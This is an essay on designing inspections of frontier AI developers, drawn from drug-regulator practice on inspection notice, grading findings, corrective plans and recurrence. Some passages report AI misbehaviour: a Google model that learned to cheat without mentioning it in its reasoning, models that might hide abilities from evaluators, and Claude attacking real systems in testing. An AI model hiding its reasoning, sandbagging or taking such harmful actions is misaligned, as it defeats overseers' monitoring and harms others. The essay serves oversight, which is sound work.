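Foreign drug factories have had up to 12 weeks' notice of FDA inspections, according to *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. Most American factories get no notice. According to RAPS, Mary Denigan-Macauley of the GAO told lawmakers that notice lets foreign companies fix problems before investigators arrive, so investigators are less likely to see how a factory normally runs.

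Some companies have used the time before an inspection to fake compliance. In an account that Chemjobber reproduces, an FDA investigator planned an unannounced visit to a plant in northern India for a Monday in January 2014. He feared the plant had heard about it, so he and a colleague arrived a day early. In the quality control laboratory, they found dozens of workers backdating documents and a notebook listing the ones they still had to fabricate. A single case cannot show how common this was, but it shows that word of a surprise visit can get out.

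The FDA dropped that early programme in 2015. In March 2022 it began a more careful pilot in India and China, which could measure what difference notice makes. According to the GAO, the FDA plans about 250 unannounced inspections and 250 with at least eight weeks' notice. "Unannounced" can include up to 72 hours' warning. The FDA intends to compare the number and type of violations, and the costs. By May 2024 it had started 142 of these inspections, 110 of them unannounced.

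According to an internal review of the first phase in India, investigators on two visits found another country's regulator already there. They couldn't complete two other visits, one because the factory had gone out of business and the other because the factory said it wasn't ready. In October 2025 Sweeney reported that the pilot was about 61% complete and that the FDA was still evaluating it.

In May 2025, without waiting for the result, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories. It argued that it found serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as at home, even though foreign companies had been told of inspections in advance. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections* describes a GAO report that found similar levels of deficiencies at foreign and domestic drug factories. The two comparisons may cover different years and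 products. Neither shows the effect of notice, because foreign factories can differ from American ones in many other ways.

The practice has nonetheless changed quickly. Lachman Consultants (2026) quote FDA figures from August 2026 for the agency's offices in India and China. In India, the share of inspections that were unannounced rose from 47% of 139 in the 2025 financial year to 87% of 76 in the 2026 year to date. In China, it rose from 19% of 192 to 61% of 114. The Indian office made about 65 unannounced inspections in each period, so its share rose mainly because it made fewer announced ones. The figures don't show whether surprise helped inspectors find more.

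The case for surprise visits to an AI developer therefore rests on reasoning and on stories like the one from northern India. Backdating is probably harder when computers record the time of each event automatically, and the lists that B handed over on the day of notice showed what it changed before the inspectors came. Coaching is harder to detect, and three weeks is plenty of time for it. But inspectors who arrive unannounced may not find the people they need, since many of B's staff may work from home and the evaluator who ran the test might be on holiday.

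The best approach is probably to announce the main visit, keep the sample secret, and add a short unannounced visit each year to check things that don't depend on particular people being there. For example, inspectors could turn up at the on-call desk or ask to see who can access the model weights that morning.

### On site or remote

The MHRA has mixed on-site and remote inspection for years. It reports that of its 22 pharmacovigilance inspections in 2019–20, 15 combined days on site with days at the inspectors' office, six took place entirely on site and one was fully remote. Inspectors sometimes planned the office days before the visit, but more often added them afterwards to pursue a significant finding or read documents that had not been available on site.

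The FDA has used two remote tools, and the one with much more legal force is its power to require a drug factory to hand over records. It made nearly 600 of these record reviews in the 2021 financial year to gather information it would normally have collected on inspections, which the pandemic had largely stopped. Companies that refuse risk a warning letter, as two Chinese ingredient makers did according to RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*.

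Live video is voluntary, and the FDA used it only nine times between 2021 and 2023. Officials told the GAO that investigators could see only what the company chose to show them. The FDA can take action if a company refuses to let an investigator photograph a machine during a visit, but not if the company refuses to show the machine on a video tour.

All six industry groups thought records reviews would go faster with a phone call or video meeting. Because of this split, however, adding one would have turned a compulsory review into a voluntary evaluation, and investigators were reluctant to suggest it because the company could then decline. A law on AI inspections should make live questioning compulsory whether or not the inspectors are on site.

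All ten current and former investigators the GAO interviewed preferred visits to remote assessments except in limited circumstances. This was a small group, and they may have preferred the way they already worked. But FDA officials also said that a remote assessment reveals less than an inspection and takes about as much staff time, apart from travel.

That comparison may be less favourable to visits at an AI developer, where much of the evidence is already on a computer. With read-only access to B's systems, inspectors could search the logs themselves for abandoned test runs that B might leave out of an export. They could compare fingerprints and list every account with access to the weights. They could also keep checking after they left, and Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as the settings of a company's software. System access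 is better than a visit for this kind of evidence, so inspectors have little reason to travel just to read printouts of it.

Other evidence can be gathered only on site. An inspector sitting beside the on-call engineer can see whether the engineer reads alerts or dismisses them out of habit. The evaluator is more likely to say that there was no time to repeat the tasks if she can see that she and the inspector are alone, which she can't be sure of on a video call. Inspectors also find things that people have left lying about, like the notebook in the Indian laboratory.

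Inspectors need someone on their own side who can understand what they are looking at. FDA investigators working abroad have often relied on interpreters supplied by the factory under inspection, which Denigan-Macauley told lawmakers raises serious concerns about accuracy. An AI inspector who cannot read a log would depend on B's engineers in the same way. The specialist who reads it does not always have to travel. The FDA and other regulators have been trying out inspections in which one authority visits and others join by video link, and the FDA had taken part in two by May 2024. A specialist at the EU's AI Office could join a visit in California this way.

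For developer B, the inspectors could have recalculated the score and compared the fingerprints remotely the week before the visit. They would have arrived on Monday knowing about the 40 time-outs, with five days to find out why nobody had repeated the tasks.

### One day or five

In April 2026 the FDA began testing much shorter visits. The FDA (2026) reported about 46 "one-day inspectional assessments" by the end of that month, in areas including food, medical products and clinical research. Most ended with no action, and investigators extended some when they found something significant. The FDA hopes to inspect more sites this way and disrupt them less.

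The FDA has not published a detailed protocol for its one-day visits. Richardson and Snow (2026) infer in *One Day at a Time* that investigators probably walk round the site, read a few records, check that the company does what its registration says, and see whether it fixed earlier problems. The one-day visits have no minimum coverage, whereas a full FDA inspection of a drug factory must cover at least four of six systems, such as production and laboratory controls, and an abbreviated inspection must cover at least two.

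The early results are weak evidence that one day is enough. The FDA picked sites with good records and simple operations, so most would probably have passed a longer inspection. It plans to judge the pilot by how long visits last, how often investigators extend them, and how useful the findings are for choosing later targets. None of these measures would show what the short visits missed. To find out, the FDA would have to send a second team to some of the same sites soon afterwards for a full inspection.

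The FDA's pilot excludes higher-risk and more complex facilities, so frontier developers would not qualify. The invented visit to B suggests why such facilities are excluded. After one day, the inspectors had read an evaluation report and a protocol that both looked fine, and they did not see the time-outs until Tuesday.

A one-day visit could still be useful alongside the full one, particularly just after a release. Two inspectors could check that the model on sale is the one staff tested, and that the approver had the results before signing. If something looked wrong, they could stay longer. Richardson and Snow note that FDA investigators don't have to say on arrival that they plan to stay only a day, and AI inspectors shouldn't have to either.

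## Grading findings as critical, major or minor

By Friday the inspectors at developer B have several provisional findings. B needs to know which problem to fix first, and the inspectorate needs to know whether any problem is serious enough to act on immediately. Medicines inspectors deal with both questions by grading each finding.

### What the grades mean

The common reference for factory inspections is guidance that PIC/S (2019) issued to help its members grade findings consistently. A finding is critical if the fault has produced a medicine that harms patients, or creates a significant risk of producing one. It is also critical if the manufacturer has committed fraud or falsified products or data. A finding is major if it is less serious than that but the factory may be making a medicine that doesn't match its licence, applying required controls ineffectively, or releasing batches without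 proper checks. Any other departure from GMP is an "other" finding, which many inspectorates call minor. Inspectors usually comment on a one-off slip without grading it.

Inspectors may also grade a finding "other" because they have too little information to grade it higher. The lowest grade can therefore mean that a fault is small or that its size is not yet known. The TGA, Australia's medicines regulator, warns manufacturers that its "other" findings are not minor and that they must investigate the true extent of each. An AI inspectorate would do better to have a separate label for findings it can't grade yet and to set a date for grading them.

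The MHRA grades pharmacovigilance findings by their effect on patients instead of on a product, which suits AI better. A finding is critical if the fault harms patients' rights, safety or well-being, poses a potential risk to public health, or seriously breaks the law or guidelines. It is major if the fault could do such harm or breaks the rules less seriously, and minor if the fault is unlikely to affect patients. The top two grades are hard to tell apart, because a critical fault "poses a potential risk" to public health and a major one "could potentially pose a risk". Inspectors would struggle to grade consistently from those phrases alone, so they also need worked examples and past cases.

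### From first impression to final grade

Under the PIC/S procedure, inspectors first ask whether there is clear evidence of a critical fault, such as a maker of sterile medicines never having shown that its sterilisation works. If the evidence is less clear, they give the finding an initial grade, then consider together all the factors that raise or lower the risk. They can keep the initial grade or move it one level up or down.

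Risk goes up if the medicine is easily contaminated, if managers failed to spot the danger and limit it, or if the company had already promised to fix the same fault. It goes down if the product is low-risk or the company has taken effective action. These factors don't automatically change a finding's grade. Inspectors raise it only if the finding, with these factors taken into account, meets the definition of the higher grade. Before lowering a critical grade, they should consider any medicine that has already reached the market.

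Inspectors grade fraud, such as inventing a test result, as critical even if the medicine is fine and nobody could get hurt. The PIC/S examples of critical findings also include missing manufacturing records, so a company can't avoid a critical finding by keeping no record instead of a false one.

Several lesser findings can together justify a higher grade. Related "other" findings are major if together they show that a whole system has failed, and a group of lesser findings can become critical if inspectors identify a risk of harm. The findings must all relate to the same underlying fault, and the inspectors must explain why the combination is more serious than the individual findings. These requirements should stop inspectors from grouping unrelated slips to make a company look worse.

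A working second safeguard can lower a finding's grade. Suppose a factory stores its printed packaging in such disorder that staff could put a medicine in the wrong pack. Inspectors may lower the grade if the factory has a camera system that checks every pack and has shown that the system works. But in *Criticality classifications of deviations* (2020), Kern and Schneider, who work for the German drug company Merck KGaA, read the guidance as making a batch with a dangerous defect critical even when the factory's own controls catch it. The two positions are compatible if inspectors first grade the finding without giving credit for the catch, and then decide whether the safeguard justifies moving down one level.

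### One verdict for the whole visit

EU inspectorates grade each finding as critical, major or minor, but the FDA does not, according to *A global Approach to Classification of GMP Deficiencies?* The FDA instead puts the whole inspection into one of three classes. "No action indicated" means that investigators found nothing objectionable, or nothing serious enough to pursue. "Voluntary action indicated" means that they found problems but the agency does not plan to take regulatory action. "Official action indicated" means that the agency should take regulatory action.

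A company can tell from a single class whether the regulator intends to act, but can learn little about which fault matters most. Brazil's regulator, ANVISA, grades each finding and then uses the grades to reach a verdict on the factory, under rules described in *Quality of medicines* (Geyer, Sousa and Silveira, 2018). A factory with up to five minor findings is satisfactory. With more minor findings, or fewer than five major ones, it has 120 days to show that it has met the outstanding requirements. One critical finding, or six or more major ones, makes it unsatisfactory, and it must be inspected again before it can get a certificate. A company's lawyers would notice that the rules, as described, leave out a factory with exactly five major findings, though this is probably a drafting slip.

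An AI inspectorate should copy the Brazilian arrangement but close its gap. Developers would then know what to fix first, and the public would get a verdict it could understand.

### How often inspectors use each grade

Geyer and colleagues analysed all 255 inspections that ANVISA made of foreign drug factories in 2015 and 2016. The inspectors recorded 1,171 deficiencies, of which 2.5% were critical, 40.3% major and 57.2% minor. They found critical deficiencies at only 19 factories, but 32 were rated unsatisfactory. Under ANVISA's rules, the other 13 must have failed for having too many major deficiencies.

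The MHRA's pharmacovigilance inspectors also rarely grade findings as critical, but the balance between major and minor findings has varied. *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report 2015 2016* records more minor findings than major ones, while *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report 2016 2017* records almost twice as many major findings as minor ones.

| Inspectorate and period | Findings | Critical | Major | Minor |
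|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANVISA, foreign factories, 2015–16 | 1,171 | 2.5% | 40.3% | 57.2% |
| MHRA, pharmacovigilance, 2015–16 | 216 | 5.1% | 43.5% | 51.4% |
| MHRA, pharmacovigilance, 2016–17 | 240 | 2.5% | 62.5% | 35.0% |
| MHRA, pharmacovigilance, 2019–20 | 127 | 3.9% | 59.8% | 36.2% |
| MHRA, pharmacovigilance, 2021–22 | 169 | 3.6% | 42.6% | 53.8% |

Companies' behaviour may have changed between those years, but the MHRA also chose different companies and processes to inspect. The counts also depend on how inspectors record breaches. The MHRA often groups several breaches into one finding, so ten small faults could appear as ten minor findings or one major one. A fall in the number of findings at an AI developer would therefore be weak evidence that the company had become safer.

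Comparing inspectorates is harder still. ANVISA failed 12.5% of the foreign factories it inspected, whereas Geyer and colleagues put the equivalent figures for Canada, the EU and the United States at 1% to 3%. Geyer and colleagues suggest that the agencies judge factories differently, or that some factories work to a different standard when producing for Brazil, but the figures can't show which explanation is right.

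### Whether two inspectors would agree

In the FDA's clinical-trial programme, the investigator who makes the visit recommends a class, and a separate office that knows the drug and the trial in detail makes the final decision. McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney (2025), in *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, compared the recommendations with the final decisions for 2,836 routine inspections between 2017 and 2023. The office changed only 99 of the recommendations, or about 3.5%.

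That figure makes the system look better than it is. Investigators recommended no action after 82.5% of the inspections, so an office that chose "no action" every time would have agreed with them that often. Agreement was much worse for the most serious class. Investigators recommended official action 26 times, and the office agreed only eight times. It changed 16 of the others to voluntary action and two to no action. It also moved 60 inspections to a more serious class, including one straight from no action to official action.

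Most of the changes concerned whether staff had followed the trial's protocol or kept adequate records. How serious such a breach is depends on the details. McGuire and colleagues compare two cases in which staff broke an entry rule on volunteers' weight. One volunteer was slightly over the limit and came to no harm, while the other was below the minimum and suffered kidney injury from the trial drug. An investigator on site may not know enough about the drug to tell how much a breach matters, which is a good reason to let a specialist review the grade.

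The study leaves out for-cause inspections, which lead to most official action, and 26 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. The reviewing office also had the investigator's report, so its decisions do not show whether two people would independently reach the same grade.

*Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings* (Sellers, Mihaescu and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to such a test, although it compares what inspectors found, not how they graded it. It covers 49 inspections in which the FDA and European inspectors examined the same site for the same trial. At sites run by doctors conducting a trial, when at least one of the two found problems with following the protocol, both did 88% of the time. The figure was 68% for documents, 58% for protecting volunteers and 43% for handling the trial drug. At the companies running the trials, agreement on trial management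 was 89%.

These rates are generous, because the agencies counted as agreeing if each found any fault in the same broad area, even a different one. Sellers and colleagues also removed findings that reflected known differences between the two sets of rules. Even so, the European inspectors recorded nearly twice as many findings, 620 compared with 335. The two teams may have read different records or spent different amounts of time on site, so some of the disagreement may not reflect differences in judgement.

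An AI inspectorate could cheaply test whether its inspectors grade consistently by giving several of them the same written findings, asking each to grade them without seeing the others' answers, and discussing the cases on which they disagree. It should also have somebody outside the visiting team grade every possible critical finding before reading the team's recommendation. FDA investigators differ in how often they report serious problems, and a developer facing a delayed release will ask whether another inspector would have given the same grade.

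### Grading a disaster that has not happened

Inspectors can judge "significant risk" in a factory because somebody has usually measured the danger. PIC/S treats contamination of one medicine by another as critical if it exceeds, or is likely to exceed, a health-based exposure limit. No such limit exists for judging a skipped test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon. Inspectors can't estimate the risk from past injuries either, because this harm should never happen even once.

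Medicines inspectors sometimes grade a finding as critical before anyone is hurt. The MHRA made six critical findings in 2021–22 and did not identify an injured patient in its explanation of any of them. One concerned two related medicines that required a pregnancy prevention programme, the first already on sale and the second about to launch. The company was breaking the rules for the first medicine and blamed a lack of resources. It planned to use the same system for the second, and had no procedures showing who would handle the extra work. The MHRA graded this as critical because nobody could be sure that the system would control the risks after the launch. An AI developer whose staff were already behind on monitoring alerts, and who planned to release another model without hiring anyone, would be in much the same position.

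American nuclear regulators also have to grade faults that could contribute to a disaster they have hardly ever seen. For many findings, they estimate how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core. An increase of more than one in 10,000 gets the worst grade. They can do this because engineers know how often pumps and valves fail and how a reactor depends on them. Nobody has comparable failure rates for AI safeguards, so a probability calculated for an AI finding would mostly reflect guesses.

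A more practical substitute is to ask which safeguards would still prevent the harm after the failure. Inspectors would start with what the model can do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, assesses the model against set capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. If a model has reached a dangerous level, or the developer can't show that it hasn't, the inspectors would list the remaining safeguards and ask for evidence that each one works. A failure that leaves no working safeguard would be critical, even if it hadn't yet caused any harm.

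Inspectors would also ask whether the failure undermined a decision. Google sets out the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss-of-control risk. If inspectors found one of these assumptions was false, they could ask whether the release would still have been justified. That question is easier to answer than how likely a catastrophe is, and the answer depends on documents the company wrote.

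Both tests have weaknesses. If the developer sets the capability level too high, a dangerous model will pass as safe and the grades will be too low. Safeguards that look separate can also fail together. A model that recognises when it is being tested could hide its abilities from evaluators and behave well when monitored, so if a single fault could defeat several safeguards, inspectors should count them as one. Few AI safeguards are as dependable as the camera that checks every pack of medicine. A filter can check every request to a chatbot and still miss some harmful ones, so inspectors should be slow to lower a grade because such a safeguard is in place.

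The opposite danger is that inspectors grade every finding as critical, since someone can always describe how a missing signature could lead to a catastrophe. Requiring inspectors to name the safeguards that have failed would limit this.

### Definitions and examples for AI

The three definitions could read as follows, with those tests replacing "significant risk". "Severe harm" means the harms named in the law or the regulator's guidance, such as mass casualties or loss of control of a model.

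- **Critical:** a failure that has caused severe harm; or that leaves no working safeguard on a model that could cause it, or that the developer cannot show to be incapable of it; or any falsification or deliberate concealment of safety evidence.
- **Major:** a failure of a required safety process that could have led to a wrong decision or weakened a safeguard, where another working safeguard remains or good evidence shows that the model cannot cause severe harm.
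- **Minor:** any other departure from a requirement.

Developer B's test shows how the procedure would work. B approved its model on a score of 34%, but the 40 tasks that timed out could have raised the score to as much as 50%. B's framework requires stronger safeguards at 40%, and B had not added them. The finding is initially graded critical, because B could not show that the model was below the threshold and had no other protection in place if it wasn't.

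Suppose the model solves nine of the 40 tasks when B reruns them. Its score rises to 37.6%, still below the threshold, and the inspectors lower the grade to major. They should not lower it to minor, because B's process failed and the executive approved the release without knowing that. If they found that somebody had left the time-outs out of the memo to get the model approved, that would be concealment, and the finding would be critical whatever the new score.

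The table grades five more invented findings.

| Finding | Grade | Reason | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff released a model without the biological-weapons test that the framework requires; the previous model had scored just below the threshold | Critical | Nobody knows whether the model needs stronger safeguards, and it doesn't have them | Major if the stronger safeguards were already on and staff had shown that they worked |
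| A manager changed a test score from 41% to 39% in the report | Critical | This is falsified evidence, whatever the model can do | Evidence that it was an honest typing error |
| Internal agents ran for three weeks without the required monitoring | Major | They ran in a closed network, and staff had tested that they could not get out | Critical if the agents were capable of severe harm and could reach the internet |
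| Two former employees could still access a model's weights, nobody had reviewed access for a year, and the logs did not record downloads | Major | Each gap might be minor if the other controls worked, but together they mean that a theft could go unnoticed | Critical if the weights were those of a dangerous model and no other control protected them |
| The security training log lacks dates for three of 60 staff, all of whom have certificates | Minor | The staff did the training | Major if the company had no training records at all |

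The last row follows PIC/S, which lists a lack of training records as an example of a major finding. The fourth row applies the rule on combining findings. The inspectors could not combine B's less sensitive alert with findings like those, because the alert concerns what internal agents do rather than who can reach the weights.

### Google's accidental penalty

A real disclosure is harder to grade than an invented one. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training mistake at Google. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

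The model seems to have learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's longer report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of cheating in its answers became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

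An inspector could record a finding only if Google had broken a requirement. Google says its practice is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. If the company's framework or procedures include that rule, the accident was a breach. Otherwise, the inspector could only comment on the accident.

Assuming the rule is written down, the evidence does not clearly show a critical fault. The run was small and not part of any production model, and Google published the mistake instead of hiding it. The initial grade should be major, because a control failed in a way that weakens another safeguard. The failure was also hard to see, since anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was cheating less.

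The small scale of the run is a reason to lower the grade to minor. Before doing so, an inspector should ask how Google discovered the mistake, whether the same setting had reached any other run, and what would have stopped it from reaching a production model. An automatic check of every run's settings would count as a second safeguard if Google could show that it worked. The finding should stay major until the inspector has seen evidence of such a check, because if an engineer just happened to notice this mistake, the next one might go unnoticed.

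The regulator should give Google credit for its openness when deciding what to do next, but the grade should depend on the fault. PIC/S lists a company's cooperation among the factors to consider when choosing an enforcement action, and a regulator could reasonably respond to this finding by asking only for proof of the fix. The finding would have been critical if Google had trained a dangerous production model in the same way and relied on that model's reasoning as the only safeguard against misbehaviour.

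## Following up findings and tracking recurrence

Novo Nordisk closed its internal investigation before anyone had corrected the faulty procedure or confirmed that the missing reports had reached the FDA. An inspectorate makes the same mistake if it closes a finding when the company has only promised to fix the problem. Medicines inspectorates ask for a plan with dates, and after the most serious findings they go back to check whether the plan worked.

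### From the finding to a plan

The MHRA sends a company its pharmacovigilance inspection report within 25 working days of the closing meeting, or of receiving the last document it asked for. The company then has 25 working days to reply. For each finding, it must give the root cause, a further assessment of the effects, and a corrective and preventive action (CAPA) plan with due dates.

*GCP-/GVP inspections*, from the Swiss medicines regulator Swissmedic, describes the two parts of a corrective and preventive action (CAPA) plan. Corrective action fixes what the inspectors found, and preventive action stops it from happening again by addressing the root cause. Sometimes only preventive action is possible. The MHRA's *Guidance for Formulating Responses to GCP Inspection Findings* (2026) gives an example in which someone ordered a trial drug to be shipped on 6 March 2019, a day before the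 quality team approved the required documents. The company can only record that this happened, but it can stop project managers from ordering a shipment before the approval.

Companies often tell the MHRA that the root cause was "human error" or "lack of training", but the guidance warns that there is often a deeper cause. In one case from the MHRA's data on factory inspections in 2015, a company blamed human error without considering that staff had no procedure for the task. Developer B might likewise reply that its evaluators forgot to repeat the 40 tasks that timed out, even though one evaluator had asked to repeat them and her manager said there was no time. The root cause in that case is closer to a release date that nobody on the testing team could change.

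The company must also find out how far the problem extends. The MHRA's *Guidance on Responding to a GLP GCP Laboratories Inspection Report* asks a company that has searched for similar faults and found none to describe how it searched. The method matters because a search can miss cases, as Anthropic found in 2026. After finding three incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during testing, Anthropic discovered that its scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

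B's plan might look like this, with due dates counted from the day B received the report.

| Action | Type | Owner | Due | Evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the published score from 34% to 37.6% | Corrective | Head of testing | 1 week | The corrected report |
| Find and repeat tasks that ended for technical reasons in the past year's other tests | Corrective | Head of testing | 6 weeks | A list of every test searched, with old and new scores |
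| Change the scoring software so that it gives no final score while such tasks remain | Preventive | Head of engineering | 4 weeks | A trial run, with a deliberate time-out, that inspectors watch |
| List unfinished tasks and evaluators' objections in every release memo | Preventive | Executive who approves releases | 2 weeks | The next two memos, compared with the logs |
| Let the testing team postpone a release until it has finished the repeats | Preventive | Chief executive | 8 weeks | The written rule, and messages from the next release |

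An inspector should look for what such a plan avoids. If B had offered only the new software and more training, its managers could still have released the next model before testing was finished. But the inspector should not write the plan, because inspectors who design a fix may be reluctant to fault it later. The MHRA reminds companies in its guidance that its inspectors are not consultants.

Some companies now use AI to write their replies to inspection findings. The MHRA's *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses* (2026) describes one reply of more than 90 pages that did not address the deficiencies. An AI-generated reply to another serious deficiency cited references that do not exist, and the time needed to review it rose from about four hours to more than 20. The MHRA accepts AI drafting if somebody with authority checks the facts and signs the reply, but it may reject replies that are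 inaccurate or too long. An AI developer could produce such documents especially easily, so its inspectorate should also set a page limit.

### Closing the inspection and closing the finding

Once the MHRA and the company agree on the plan, the MHRA issues a final report and closes the inspection, even though many of the actions may still be months away. Factories can receive their certificate at a similar stage, because the MHRA's *Good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice* ties it to the inspector's acceptance of the proposed actions and dates.

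This saves inspectors from keeping hundreds of files open, but an AI inspectorate that oversees a handful of developers has less need for it. It should close a finding only after seeing evidence that the company completed each action and that the failure has stopped. The inspectorate should agree with the company on a threshold for judging that the failure has stopped before either knows the result.

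Anthropic's tests after its incidents show how hard it would be to choose one afterwards. When Anthropic simulated one of the situations, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. That is a large improvement, but few people would call the problem fixed. Anthropic also warns that simulation results may not carry over to the real world.

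If an MHRA pharmacovigilance inspection produces a critical finding, the agency will probably inspect the company again within 12 to 18 months, focusing on the actions the company agreed to take. Without a critical finding there is no set date, and the MHRA decides when to return based on risk. A frontier developer may have replaced its leading model after 12 to 18 months, so AI inspectors may need to return sooner. A week would be too soon, though, because they would see the new software but not how managers behave when a release is late.

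Inspectors would do better to check B at its next release, when it faces the same pressure again. After a critical finding, they should return before the developer relies on the faulty process for another important decision, and within six months at the latest. They could check the simpler actions remotely as each due date passes.

### When the company does not fix it

In pharmacovigilance cases, if a company's reply is still inadequate after the second round of review, the MHRA inspector may refer the case to the Compliance Management Team, which advises on difficult cases. The team also considers every critical finding, and major findings that are likely to become critical because of the company's management culture or its record of poor fixes. A company that repeatedly fails to fix major findings as promised can therefore draw senior attention before it has a critical one.

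If a critical finding remains unresolved, for example, the team can recommend passing the case to an Inspection Action Group, which advises the MHRA's directors. The group has most often recommended an early re-inspection, and in most cases the inspectors then found adequate progress. A minority of companies came back to the group for stronger measures.

The MHRA's *Actions as a result of referral to the Inspection Action Group (“IAG”)* (2025) describes those measures. The group that handles pharmacovigilance can issue an infringement notice, refer the case to criminal investigators, or start the process of suspending or revoking a medicine's marketing authorisation. The group that handles factories can act against the manufacturer's licence. The strongest measures seem rare in pharmacovigilance, where the MHRA lists only one infringement notice, issued to Omega Pharma in 2013 and since closed.

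The factory inspectorate introduced its Compliance Management Team in 2013 to deal with companies before their problems became critical. According to the MHRA's *Overview of compliance management escalation processes used by the GMP Inspectorate* (2017), new factory cases before the Inspection Action Group fell from 23 in 2012 to 10 in 2016. The new team took on 15 to 18 cases a year from 2014. Earlier intervention may have kept some companies from reaching the Inspection Action Group, but the MHRA could also have been sending the new team milder cases that would previously have gone to that group.

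An AI inspectorate should copy the early stage, in which senior officials who did not make the visit review the case and write to the company's chief executive. It would also need a substitute for action against a licence, because most frontier developers don't have one. In the EU, the last step could be an order to restrict or withdraw a model. The Inspection Action Group considers whether patients would lose an essential medicine, and can limit a factory to certain production lines instead of closing it. An AI regulator could similarly let hospitals keep using a developer's existing model while barring the developer from using its next one internally.

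### What counts as recurrence

PIC/S defines a recurring deficiency as one that inspectors also identified at a previous inspection and that the company has not properly corrected. A fault that inspectors missed last time therefore does not count as recurring, even if it is years old. Nor does a similar failure that has an unrelated cause, if the company properly corrected the first one.

Recurrence is one factor that can raise a finding's grade. PIC/S allows a higher grade when the company's quality system has seriously failed to identify or deal with the likely root causes and nothing else reduces the risk. It also allows one when other circumstances, such as an unreasonable delay in carrying out the fix, make the finding meet the definition of the higher grade. Inspectors are expected to understand why the fault came back before they raise the grade.

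In one MHRA case from 2021–22, a company had failed to send regulators periodic safety reports for two active substances. These reports review whether a medicine's benefits still outweigh its risks. Inspectors graded the finding major. At the next inspection, reports for four substances were missing, and inspectors raised the grade to critical. Regulators had lost the chance to review the medicines' safety, and the company had failed to fix a problem it knew about.

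The second company already had a critical finding for putting out-of-date patient leaflets into packs of medicine. When the inspectors returned, they found it had kept packing old leaflets long after the deadline, and its website also had an old leaflet. The finding stayed critical because there was no higher grade. An inspectorate therefore needs the escalation process as well as the grades, because grades alone don't distinguish a company that has ignored a critical finding from one that has just received its first.

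Inspectors can also weigh a failure to fix earlier findings together with new faults. The MHRA's *GCP inspection metrics 2019-2020* describes a clinical-trial case in which inspectors gave a critical grade because the company had not carried out its plan for earlier major findings and had new problems in handling safety reports.

The MHRA's 2021–22 figures separate visits prompted by an earlier critical finding from the others.

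| Reason for inspection | Inspections | Critical | Major | Minor | Findings per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, such as a tip | 9 | 2 | 15 | 22 | 4.3 |
| Earlier critical finding | 5 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 |
| Routine, first inspection | 6 | 1 | 18 | 21 | 6.7 |
| Routine, re-inspection | 12 | 1 | 31 | 41 | 6.1 |

The five return visits produced two critical findings, the missing safety reports and the leaflets, but only the leaflets had been a critical finding before. The missing reports had been a major finding, so the MHRA must have returned to that company because of some other, critical problem. Only one of the five visits therefore found an earlier critical problem that was still critical, which is a recurrence rate of 20% rather than 40%.

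With so few visits, even that figure of one in five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Other years provide little more data. In 2018–19, only two of the MHRA's 18 inspections followed earlier critical findings, according to *MHRA´s Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics*, a trade news item. An AI inspectorate will have numbers this small for years, so it should publish the individual cases alongside any percentage.

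### Calculating a recurrence rate

Suppose inspectors found 12 faults at a developer last year. This year they re-examine the areas covered by eight of those findings, and three of the faults have come back. The recurrence rate is three out of eight, or 37.5%. Dividing by all 12 gives 25%, but that assumes the company fixed the four faults nobody checked. An inspectorate that divided by all its findings could lower its recurrence rate by checking fewer of them.

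The true figure for all 12 findings could be from 25%, if all four unchecked findings were fixed, to 58%, if none of them were. If inspectors chose the eight because they doubted those fixes, 37.5% is probably too high for the whole group. When inspectors can't re-examine every finding, they should choose some at random and report those results separately.

The count also depends on which findings inspectors treat as the same fault. If they code findings by the control that failed, B's unrepeated tasks and a skipped security review would look unrelated, though both might have happened because nobody could delay a release. Coding by root cause would show the connection, but a code as broad as "poor management" would turn almost any new fault into a recurrence. Inspectors could give each finding two codes, one for the control that failed and one for the reason it failed. They could then count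 recurrences by the first and use the second to look for patterns.

A simple percentage counts a recurring critical finding the same as a recurring minor one. Suppose the eight re-examined findings were one critical, three major and four minor, and inspectors weight them 10, 3 and 1, for a total of 23. If three minor findings recur, the weighted rate is 3 out of 23, or 13%. If the critical finding and two minor ones recur, it is 12 out of 23, or 52%. The unweighted rate is 37.5% in both cases. Because the weights depend on judgement, the inspectorate should publish both the weighted and unweighted rates.

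Time also matters, because the longer a fix has been in use, the more likely it is to have failed. If inspectors return six months after the company completed its eight fixes, the fixes have been in use for a combined four years, so three recurrences give a rate of 0.75 per year of use. After 18 months, the combined total is 12 years and the rate is 0.25. This method is rough, because each fix's time in use should be counted only until the fault returns, if that date is known. For AI, the number of times staff used a process may be a better measure than calendar time. For example, if a developer released six models in a year, its release procedure had six chances to fail.

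### A new model with an old fault

Inspectors can usually return to the same product and process at a drug company, but at an AI developer the model may be gone, the team may have been renamed, and a similar failure may come from different code. If inspectors treated a finding as new whenever one of these had changed, they would hardly ever record a recurrence.

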